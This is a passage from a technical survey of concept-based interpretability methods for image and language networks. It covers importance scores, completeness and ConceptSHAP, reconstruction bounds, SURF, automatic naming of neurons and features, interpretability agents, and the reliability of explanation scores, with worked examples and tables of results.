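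Fel and colleagues proved that four methods get the best possible result on all three tests if the concepts come from the penultimate layer, after which the network only computes a weighted sum. The four are gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep the concept in place. Sobol indices are not among them because they rank a concept that contributes −1 above one that contributes 0.5, although removing the first would raise the class score.

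The theorem offers only limited support for occlusion, because occlusion and the deletion test both work by setting concept strengths to zero. In a weighted sum, the effects of removing each concept add up, so the ranking has to be right. The result also holds for any dictionary, even one of random directions, so at this layer the tests can detect a bad ranking but not a bad set of concepts.

In experiments on ResNet50, all three tests gave better results for later layers, and Fel and colleagues took this as a reason to extract concepts near the end of the network. One likely cause is that less of the network remains after a late layer, so the network's output is closer to a weighted sum of that layer's concepts. The concepts in earlier layers may be just as useful.

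### From one image to a class

The most important concept for a class may not contribute to a particular mistake. The methods above also score concepts for single images, so Fel and colleagues could describe each concept by two numbers. Its prevalence is the number of images in which it is the most important concept, and its reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A pile of round, yellow objects was the most important in others, and the network classified only 40% of those correctly.

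They also plotted the images so that those with similar concept importance scores were close together. Like SpRAy, this groups images by how the network classified them, but it uses concept scores instead of heatmaps. The plot helped to explain mistakes. The network had labelled an orange as a lemon, apparently because of its peel, and had given a cathedral roof the same label, apparently because of its wedge shape. However, low reliability alone doesn't show that a concept misled the network, since pictures of piles may be harder to classify for other reasons.

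### Completeness

Every concept in a set can have a high TCAV score even if the set leaves out much of what the network uses. Yeh and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness score for the whole set.

1. Measure the similarity between each concept direction and the activation at each part of the image, and set low values to zero. This gives the concept scores $v(x)$.
2. Train a small network $g$, with 500 hidden units, to turn the concept scores back into activations.
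3. Feed these activations to the rest of the original network, $h$, and measure how often the answer is correct.
4. Compare this accuracy with that of the original network $f$, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, $a_r$, from both:

$$\eta = \frac{\max_g \mathrm{acc}\big(h(g(v(x)))\big) - a_r}{\mathrm{acc}\big(f(x)\big) - a_r}$$

If the network's accuracy is 90%, random guessing gets 10% and the version that uses only the concepts gets 70%, completeness is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. Accuracy is measured against the labels, so reproducing the network's mistakes does not raise completeness. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand those mistakes.

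The paper uses a logical puzzle to show why a set of concepts needs its own score. In the puzzle, a network answers "yes" when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and the inputs are independent coin flips. Knowing all but one of the inputs is no better than guessing, so the completeness of that set is 0, and adding the last input raises it to 1. TCAV would probably miss all of these concepts. Whether raising one input favours "yes" or "no" depends on the others, so the slope would be positive about half the time, and TCAV's significance test discards such concepts.

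Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts that are complete. They keep the original network fixed and adjust the concept directions $c$ and the small network $g$ to maximise

$$\log P\big[h_y(g(v_c(x)))\big] + \lambda_1 N(c) - \lambda_2 D(c).$$

The first term is the log probability the network gives the correct label $y$ when it receives only the concept scores. $N(c)$ is the average similarity between each concept and its nearest image patches, so it favours concepts whose examples look alike. $D(c)$ is the average similarity between different concepts, and subtracting it keeps them from becoming duplicates. Unlike ICE and CRAFT, the method finds one set of concepts for all classes.

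In a test with artificial shapes, people recognised all five relevant shapes from the new method's concepts, compared with an average of 3.875 from PCA's. An automatic score of how well the discovered directions distinguished the shapes ranked the methods in the same order as the human test, with 0.98 for the new method, 0.876 for PCA, 0.864 for K-means and 0.741 for ACE. The test favoured the new method, because only it used the correct answers to choose its concepts. All the methods also had the advantage of being given the number of concepts to find.

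### Dividing completeness among the concepts

ConceptSHAP, from the same paper, uses Shapley values to divide the completeness score among the concepts. For $m$ concepts, the score of concept $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{S} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over every subset of the other concepts, including the empty one. The fraction is the probability that exactly the concepts in $S$ come before concept $i$ in a random order.

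Suppose concept A has a completeness of 0.6 alone, concept B has 0.5 alone, and the two together have 0.7. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.4. B adds 0.5 or 0.1, so its score is 0.3. The two scores add up to 0.7. Scoring each concept alone would count their shared information twice, and measuring only what each adds to the other would omit it. In the coin-flip puzzle with two inputs, each input alone has a completeness of 0 and both together have 1, so each scores 0.5.

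Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions. The scores add up to the total completeness, interchangeable concepts get equal scores, and a concept that never adds to completeness gets zero. The fourth is that the scores for a weighted sum of two completeness measures equal the same weighted sum of the scores for each measure. Meeting these conditions makes the division consistent but doesn't ensure that the concepts are meaningful.

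Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Yeh and colleagues found 70 concepts for a network that recognises 50 kinds of animals, and 53 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Fifty-three concepts have about 9 quadrillion subsets, so only an estimate is practical. A version of the score for single classes showed that classes shared concepts. A grass texture, for example, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

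The method also works on text. For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Two represented negative language and two represented positive language. The researchers then added five typical phrases from one concept to the end of every test review and measured the average prediction, which had been 0.516 before the addition.

| Concept | Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding phrases |
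|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

All four changes went in the expected direction, but their sizes did not follow the ConceptSHAP ranking. Concept 2 had the highest score, yet concept 1 lowered the prediction far more. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps to detect mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. If so, both results can be right, because ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept helps to recover the answers across the dataset, while adding phrases tests how strongly it can change a prediction. The four ConceptSHAP scores are probably approximate, because they add up to 0.901 and the first condition requires 0.97.

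### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

Kůr and colleagues connect completeness with the reconstruction error that most discovery methods minimise. They define three errors, each a root mean squared difference over a set of inputs. The reconstruction error (RE) compares the original activations with the rebuilt ones. The fidelity error (FE) compares the network's outputs for the two. The model completeness error (MCE) is the lowest error that any function could achieve when predicting the network's outputs from the concept strengths alone. Unlike the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, it refers to the network's own outputs and not to the correct labels. They prove that

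$$\mathrm{MCE} \le \mathrm{FE} \le L \cdot \mathrm{RE}.$$

The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activation and passing it through the rest of the network is one way to predict the outputs, and the best way can't be worse. The second inequality assumes that the rest of the network has a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, so its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the activation.

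With the weights 3, −1 and 0, $L$ is the length of the weight vector, √10 ≈ 3.16. The closest approximation to the activation (2, 1, 4) using the two concepts is about (2.33, 1.33, 3.67), an error of 0.58. The output can therefore change by at most 3.16 × 0.58 ≈ 1.83. It actually changes from 5 to 5.67, about a third of the maximum.

Bhusal and colleagues argue that a low reconstruction error gives no control over the predictions. The bound shows that it gives some control for any given network, but this control is weak when $L$ is large. Researchers can calculate $L$ from the weights for the last layer, but for an earlier layer they may have to multiply the constants of all the later layers, which can give a far higher value than necessary.

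Kůr and colleagues measured how loose the bounds are on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using five discovery methods and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affected the outputs, and at the earlier stage the errors at different positions in the image also partly cancelled. The best prediction functions they could train reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, which suggests that the usual decoders waste little of the information in the concept strengths, although a better function might exist.

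Another test is whether the importance scores add up to the output. The total error is at most the fidelity error plus an additivity error, which is the difference between the sum of the scores and the output for the rebuilt activation. If the decoder and the rest of the network together form a weighted sum plus a constant, the additivity error is zero for insertion, occlusion and gradient times input. Most discovery methods meet this condition at the last layer when the output is a logit rather than a probability.

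For other outputs, they prove a bound on the error that assumes the slope changes gradually, which excludes a sharp cap like the one above. In the experiments with a non-linear decoder, the bound was hundreds of times larger than the actual error. With 50 concepts, gradient times input was off by less than 0.1 points, while insertion was off by up to 3.5 and occlusion by up to 4.5.

Under these guarantees, a small reconstruction error implies good completeness, but a large error does not imply poor completeness, because it may come from parts of the activation that the network ignores. The guarantees also do not show whether any single concept matters.

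### Objections to deletion tests

One reason Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests is that researchers don't agree on what deleting a concept means. ACE paints the relevant pixels grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, HU-MCD masks them inside the network, and CRAFT sets the concept's strength to zero. Each method was published with its own test, so the results are hard to compare.

In the small example, the measured importance of the first concept depends on how it is removed. Setting its strength to zero turns (2, 1, 3) into (0, 1, 1) and lowers the output by 6. But (0, 1, 1) still has a component along the direction (1, 0, 1), because both have a positive third entry. Removing everything along that direction gives (−0.5, 1, 0.5) and lowers the output by 7.5. A third option is to replace the concept's strength with its average over many images. If that average is 1.5, the output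 falls by only 1.5. By this last measure, a concept with the same strength in every image has no importance, however much the network relies on it.

The second reason is that deletion can produce inputs unlike any the network normally receives. A ReLU layer could never output the activation (−0.5, 1, 0.5), and photographs don't normally have grey holes. The network's reaction to such inputs may have little to do with how it treats real images. Kumar and Ahuja cite research in which a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs was deliberately altered to hide its dependence on undesirable features.

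This second objection is strongest for deletions in the image or in an early layer. After the penultimate layer, the network only computes a weighted sum, which works the same way for unusual activations as for normal ones. When part of the penultimate layer's activations is deleted, the drop in the class score is therefore exactly that part's contribution. The first objection still applies, because someone has to decide which part to delete.

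### Rebuilding the outputs from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja propose an alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which deletes nothing. It predicts each logit from the explanation by multiplying every concept's strength by its importance for that class and adding the results. The idea is that a reader would have to do roughly this calculation to get from the explanation to the answer. If the prediction needs another trained network, as it does for the completeness score, the explanation leaves part of the calculation unexplained.

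SURF compares the predicted outputs with the real ones in two ways. One is the average absolute difference between the logits. The other, the probability error, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. If the network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and the explanation gives 60% and 40%, the probability error is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Both measures cover all classes, because an explanation might get the top class right and all the other classes wrong.

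To evaluate SURF, the researchers made three explanations whose order of quality they knew in advance. The network was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of objects. The first explanation was perfect, with one concept per class taken from the network's final weights. The second kept these directions but had random importances, and the third was entirely random. They compared SURF with ICE's test, which rebuilds the activations, and with the completeness test.

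| Explanation | ICE's test, same top class | Completeness test, same top class | SURF, same top class | SURF, probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

Only SURF ranked the three in the right order. ICE's test does not use importances, so it could not detect that they were random. The completeness test gave random concepts a nearly perfect score, which suggests that a flexible trained network can recover the answers even from arbitrary directions. A high completeness score is therefore poor evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

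The completeness test's 9.0% for the perfect explanation is harder to interpret. By definition, completeness depends on the best possible mapping from concepts to activations. A mapping that reproduces every logit almost certainly exists, since the network has only 101 class weight vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so training must have failed to find it. When the researchers trained the mapping with a different error measure, all three explanations scored about 6%, including the random one. These results show that the completeness test can be unreliable in practice, but they are less clear evidence against the definition. The comparison also favored SURF, because the perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF assumes.

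Kumar and Ahuja then tested existing methods with SURF, using five concepts per class on the same network. CDISCO, a method based on singular value decomposition, did worst and is not shown in the table.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
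| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |

They conclude that no earlier method is faithful to the network. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had about the same probability error as the fully random explanation. But CRAFT's concepts usually pointed to the right class, so they carried information about the answer.

Part of CRAFT's error probably comes from mismatched units. Its importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance between 0 and 1. Multiplying them by the strengths can rank the classes correctly, but there is no reason for the results to be on the same scale as the logits. The importances in MCD and HU-MCD come from the network's class weights, which are on the right scale. These two methods also use an entire subspace for each concept, while most of the others use a single direction.

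Having to predict all the logits creates another difficulty for ICE, CRAFT, MCD and HU-MCD, which learn each class's concepts only from images of that class. To predict the "chair" logit for a photograph of an aeroplane, SURF has to describe the aeroplane with chair concepts. Kumar and Ahuja name this as one reason for the large errors. The sparse autoencoder avoided the problem because it learned 505 directions from images of all the classes and used five at a time. An analyst who only wants to know why the network recognised an aeroplane may not care how well the explanation predicts the "chair" logit.

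The order also varied between networks and tasks. On VGG11, an older image network, the sparse autoencoder's probability error rose to 0.567, and ICE did better than MCD. On a network that identifies facial attributes, MCD had a smaller logit error than the sparse autoencoder (2.83 versus 3.16). For a network that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's predictions differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, while the network's own estimates were off by 5.14 years.

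SURF works only at the final layer, because its surrogate is a weighted sum and the computation from an earlier layer to the output is not. It also doesn't measure whether people can understand the concepts. Still, using SURF can change which method appears more faithful. Grobrügge and colleagues had concluded from a deletion test that HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD. Under SURF, this held only for small numbers of concepts, and MCD was more faithful for larger numbers.

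## Naming concepts automatically and scoring the names

An importance score measures how much a concept matters to a prediction, but the concept may still be an unnamed direction in activation space or an unnamed cluster of image pieces. In the methods described so far, people chose the names and often differed on the details. Naming by hand would also take too long for the large dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers have therefore automated the naming too, and use other algorithms to score the names.

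Some of these methods name a network's individual units, also called neurons, while others name the directions of a sparse autoencoder, also called features. The steps are nearly the same for both, with a direction's strength replacing a unit's activation.

### Choosing a name from a fixed list

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched the units of image classifiers to a fixed list of objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. They used a collection of images with labels for individual pixels. For each unit, the computer marks the areas of every image where the unit's activation is above a threshold, and compares them with the areas labelled with each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them:

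$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x \lvert M_k(x) \cap L_c(x) \rvert}{\sum_x \lvert M_k(x) \cup L_c(x) \rvert}$$

$M_k(x)$ is the area marked for unit $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the area labelled with concept $c$. If the marked area has 40 pixels, the area labelled "dog" has 60, and they share 25, then together they cover 75 pixels and the score for "dog" is 25/75, or a third. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest score. A unit that responds only to dogs' eyes would score poorly on "dog", because the eyes are a small part of the animal. It can get the right name only if the list of concepts includes "eye".

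*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, reports that single units are easier to interpret than random weighted sums of units, as measured by these scores. Units are therefore not arbitrary axes of activation space. Other directions may still be easier to name, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find them.

Labelling pixels takes a lot of work. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) avoids it by using CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a phrase that fits it into similar vectors. The method first scores how well each image $i$ matches each concept $j$ on a list by taking the dot product of their vectors, $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$. To name a unit, it then records the unit's average activation on each image and looks for the concept whose scores follow the same pattern across the images.

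Suppose a unit's activations on four images are 0, 0, 8 and 2. If CLIP's scores for how well the images match "stripes" are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and its scores for "grass" are 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, the unit gets the name "stripes" because those scores follow its activations more closely. Researchers can use any list of concepts without labelling new images, but CLIP's mistakes can lead to wrong names. Neither method can name a unit correctly if the right name is missing from the list.

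### Writing free descriptions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which describes a unit by writing a phrase instead of choosing from a list. MILAN learned from more than 50,000 descriptions written by people. According to *DeViL* (2023), which presents a later method, each description covered the 15 images that activated a unit most strongly, masked to show only the areas where the unit responded.

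One of MILAN's two networks estimates how likely a person would be to describe a set of image regions $E$ with the phrase $d$. The other estimates how common the phrase is overall. MILAN looks for the phrase that maximises

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d).$$

The second term penalises phrases, such as "animal", that would fit many units. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of this penalty, as these invented probabilities illustrate.

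| Phrase | Probability given the regions | Probability overall | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.41 | −0.40 |
| floppy ears | 0.05 | 0.001 | 3.91 | 0.46 |
| ears of a wet spaniel | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 4.61 | −2.30 |

With λ = 1, the oddly specific third phrase scores highest because it is so rare, while "floppy ears" scores highest with λ = 0.5. *MAMI* (2024), which builds on MILAN, omits λ from the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such descriptions, points out that MILAN's need for a curated set of human descriptions limits its use on other tasks.

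### Predicting activations from a description

Large language models can describe units without training on human descriptions of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 units of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. They also used GPT-4 to score the descriptions.

1. Explain: GPT-4 receives passages in which the unit's activation is high and writes a short description of what activates it.
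2. Simulate: GPT-4 receives only the description and a set of passages, and predicts the unit's activation at every token, which is a word or part of a word.
3. Score: the computer calculates the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}$ and the actual ones $a$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

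Suppose the actual activations for four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 1, 9 and 0. Both lists have a mean of 2.5. The products of their deviations from the mean add up to 47, and the squared deviations add up to 43 and 57. The score is therefore 47/√(43 × 57) ≈ 0.95, although the predictions missed the weaker activation on the last token and included a false one on the second.

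Predicting 1 for the third token and 0 for the others would score even higher, at 0.97. A simulation can therefore score highly just by finding the peak. Multiplying all the predictions by ten would not change the score.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed two scores that take less compute because they need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model is given the description and several passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model classifies each passage by whether the marked tokens fit the description.

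One example in the paper is a feature for American football positions, specifically the tight end. The right answer is yes if "tight end" is marked, and no if "about" and "men" are marked in a passage about offensive line coaches, even though that passage is about football. Fuzzing therefore tests whether the description identifies the right words, while a description that identifies only the right topic can succeed at detection.

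A fourth score, purity, measures whether a feature activates strongly only on the described concept. A language model labels how well each passage fits the description, and the passages are ranked by activation, highest first. At each fitting passage, precision is the share of passages ranked so far that fit. Purity is the mean of these values, called the average precision. If only the first and third of four passages fit, the values are 1 and 2/3, and purity is about 0.83.

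### Testing names on new images

The images that activate a unit most strongly may have several things in common, so a name based on them is only a hypothesis. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, a three-step method for image classifiers that tests each hypothesis by generating new images.

1. Select: divide the 99th percentile of a unit's activations by their median. If the result is above 10, the unit has a clear preference, and the method keeps the 20 images with the highest activations.
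2. Hypothesize: crop these images to the area with the highest activation, group similar crops, and use CLIP to choose two names for each group from a fixed list.
3. Verify: use an image generator to make pictures of each named concept, and measure the share that activate the unit strongly enough to rank in the top 1% of the original images. This share is the activation rate.

One unit's crops yielded two candidate names, "Small Round Beards" and "Curly Dense Coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the first and 0.98 for the second, so only the second passed.

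For a late layer of ResNet-50, SIEVE's names had an average activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect's. Part of this difference arises because Ji and colleagues discard names with a below-average rate and then recompute the average. If four names have rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, their average is 50%, and dropping the two lowest raises it to 70% without improving any name. Without this verification step, SIEVE's average was 72.87%, still well above CLIP-Dissect's. But SIEVE also skips units without a clear preference. This may be sensible, since any name for such a unit could mislead, but it makes the averages less comparable.

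Naming methods can be checked on the units of the final layer, because each unit represents a class and its correct name is the class name. SIEVE did about as well as CLIP-Dissect on these units. On a measure of similarity to the class names, where 1 is a perfect match, SIEVE scored 0.791 and CLIP-Dissect 0.787 with a list of 3,000 common words. With a different list, SIEVE scored 0.785 and CLIP-Dissect 0.794.

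The verification also depends on the image generator. For a network trained on satellite images, which the generator imitates poorly, SIEVE's average activation rate was 75.45%, compared with 84.40% for the same type of network trained on ordinary scenes. A high rate shows only that pictures of the concept activate the unit. A unit that responds to any dog would probably also respond to a picture of a curly-coated dog. To test whether the network used a unit that responded to cats' eyes, the researchers switched that unit off. Accuracy fell mainly for cats and their relatives.

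### Agents that design their own experiments

SIEVE applies the same test to every name. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses its own tests and revises its hypothesis based on the results. MAIA, from 2024, is one such agent for vision networks. It can combine several software tools into an experiment and run further experiments to refine its description of a unit.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's conclusions with explanations that human researchers had already published of circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out a particular task. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task consists of attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another. Earlier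 researchers had described the role of each head.

The agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, had to work out the roles itself. In each round, it wrote three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. For example, it could replace a head's output with the one the same head produced for a different sentence. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Another language model, GPT-5, then matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones.

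Across six tasks, the agent's explanations came fairly close to the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system in which the same language model received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. Letting the model design its own experiments did not consistently improve the explanations.

Haklay and colleagues argue that the comparison is flawed. When they asked Claude about the circuit in the Mary and John task, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments, so it had probably seen the published results in training. To test how much the two systems relied on memory, they mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy changed little at lower levels of noise but fell considerably when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. The systems therefore used the experimental results, although memory may have helped at lower noise levels.

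The published explanations were also not always a reliable standard. One study had described an attention head in the language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary passages, it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with this description would have lost points, perhaps wrongly.

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no published answers. If two heads have the same role, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. A grouping of heads scores high when swaps within a group change the output less than swaps between groups. Scores range from −1 to 1.

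| Grouping | Mary and John task, GPT-2 Small | Tracking objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Published by researchers | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Agent, average | 0.03 | −0.13 |
| Single answer, average | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random | −0.28 | −0.24 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but worse than the human researchers, and neither system beat the other on both tasks. This test measures whether the right heads are grouped together, but a correct group can still have a wrong description.

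### Accuracy and causal effect

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined the GPT-4 descriptions with the highest simulation scores. About 1,700 of the 300,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and the researchers randomly chose 300 of these. They used another language model to write sentences containing words that fit each description. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the unit, and checked whether these words fit the description.

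On average, 64% of the sentences containing words that fit a unit's description activated the unit (precision). Only half of the sentences that activated the unit contained such words (recall). For example, a unit described as responding to "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence but did respond to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The combined measure of precision and recall (F1) was 0.56 for the actual pairs of descriptions and units and zero when descriptions were paired with random units, so the descriptions contained real information even though they were often wrong.

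Descriptions with these errors can still get high simulation scores because Bills and colleagues calculated each score from only ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can affect the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five will is about 0.5%. Otherwise, the description could get a perfect score. Selecting the top 0.6% of descriptions by these scores probably also picked some that scored well by chance.

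Huang and colleagues then tested whether the network used the described concepts. For example, if a network completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024", they would replace a unit's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the unit carries the year, the answer should change to "2001". They applied this method to tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, such as naming a country's capital.

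For each task, the researchers ranked the units by how well GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, then replaced the activations of the top-ranked units. On most tasks, this changed the model's answers about as often as replacing the activations of random units. Descriptions of units related to numbers did somewhat better. But choosing units by how closely their activations followed the relevant words worked far better than choosing them by description.

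The descriptions may not be the only reason for this result. The researchers found no task in which changing a single unit changed the answer as expected, and even the better method needed hundreds of units. A description can be accurate even if its unit has little influence on its own. Huang and colleagues doubt that single units are the right thing to describe, which is also an argument for using directions instead.

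They also question whether ordinary language is precise enough. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". A description such as "pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A vague description is hard to prove wrong, so its score depends partly on how a language model interprets it.

### The same feature with different examples

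Sparse autoencoders have largely replaced single units in this work, and researchers often use the same kinds of scores to compare autoencoder designs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores stay the same when arbitrary choices in the procedure change. They tested all four scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the collection of text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, and their wording.

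They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. If these differences have a variance of 0.01 and changing the examples adds 0.03, the correlation is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. A value near 1 means each feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means its score is almost entirely noise. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell lists Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

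| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly affected its simulation or detection score, as one would hope, but drawing new examples made all four scores unreliable. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, while the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7%. The scores were also unstable between two similar collections of general web text. Differences between very different collections are less worrying, because a feature for computer code may really be easier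 to recognise in code than in an encyclopedia.

Average scores can hide this instability. Across four collections of text, the average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while individual features moved up and down the ranking. For simulation, detection and purity, the overlap between the ten or twenty best features from two draws was near or below the level expected by chance. With about 250 features, two random sets of ten would share 0.4 features on average. An analyst who inspects only the ten features that score best on one of these measures is therefore choosing them almost at random.

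Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that a single draw can't reliably show which autoencoder design is better. This is less certain than their conclusion about individual features, because averaging over hundreds of features may cancel much of the noise. But the differences between designs were small and not always in the same direction. The largest difference on Pythia-160M was between two designs' simulation scores, and those designs scored almost the same in fuzzing. The researchers tested one layer of each model, used the same scoring model throughout, and describe their variance estimates as approximate.

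The study examined reliability, not validity, so its results don't show whether a good score means a good description. Repeating the scoring with several draws, as the study recommends, would reveal an unstable score but not one that consistently measures the wrong thing.

### High scores without the description

A description's score should depend on its content. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that simple rules can do very well on standard tests without using the description. Chen studied fuzzing tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.

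The tests use passages of 17 tokens. The program cuts each activating passage to put the strongest activation in the middle, and 91.3% of these passages had their peak at the ninth token. The program marks the tokens with high activations, which usually include the ninth. In the other passages, it marks tokens at positions that rarely include the ninth. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked can therefore separate the two kinds of passage.

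Chen measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on the others. The rule scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models given the descriptions. Activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and the others 3.6, and another rule based on this difference scored 0.969.

The first result depends on which tokens were marked, which Neuronpedia had not stored. Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code but had to infer which version the website had used. If the marks in the non-activating passages were at random positions, the rule would score only 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. The counting rule doesn't depend on the positions of the marks.

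Chen found a different shortcut in OpenAI's published simulation data, which list each unit's five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting full activation throughout these five passages and none elsewhere gave an average score of 0.227 for 400 units, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen devised this rule after examining the data, and GPT-4 could not have used it because it did not see the order of the passages. The comparison still shows that a method can score this high without knowing which words activate the unit.

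There is little evidence that language models take these shortcuts. In the fuzzing tests, the middle token's marking pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 passages per model, and the models rarely followed it. They tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks worked well, but this could have other causes.

Chen also used a commercial model called Jev to predict activations for 49 features, first on the stored passages and then on new ones in which the peak could be anywhere. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331. The new passages were also longer and included a different share of non-activating text, so the position of the peak may explain only part of the drop. The features' ranking stayed fairly similar (rank correlation 0.732), so the study does not show that the shortcuts distort comparisons between features, although one scoring model and 49 features may be too few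 to detect this.

The new passages also showed that the descriptions helped to predict which words activate a feature, even without the positional cue. When Chen gave Jev the descriptions of other features instead, its score fell from 0.331 to 0.013. The score of an openly available model with 8 billion parameters fell similarly, from 0.194 to 0.019. Chen recommends publishing every score alongside the best score achievable without the description. That comparison would not show whether a feature is specific to the trained network, since features of networks with random weights can also score well.

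### Medical experts and feature descriptions

All of these scores rely on a language model to interpret the descriptions. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) also had people interpret them. They trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors that a medical search system uses to match questions with documents. A language model described each feature after seeing the documents and questions that activated it most and two documents that did not activate it.

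Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features, each with a new passage, and rated on a four-point scale whether the passage would activate the feature. Half of the passages did, and the experts had no marked words or positional cues to rely on. Their average ratings were correct for 27 of the 30 passages, and all three errors were activating passages that they rated as non-activating. The correlation between the average ratings and the correct answers was 0.81. These results suggest that the descriptions were useful to people who knew the subject.

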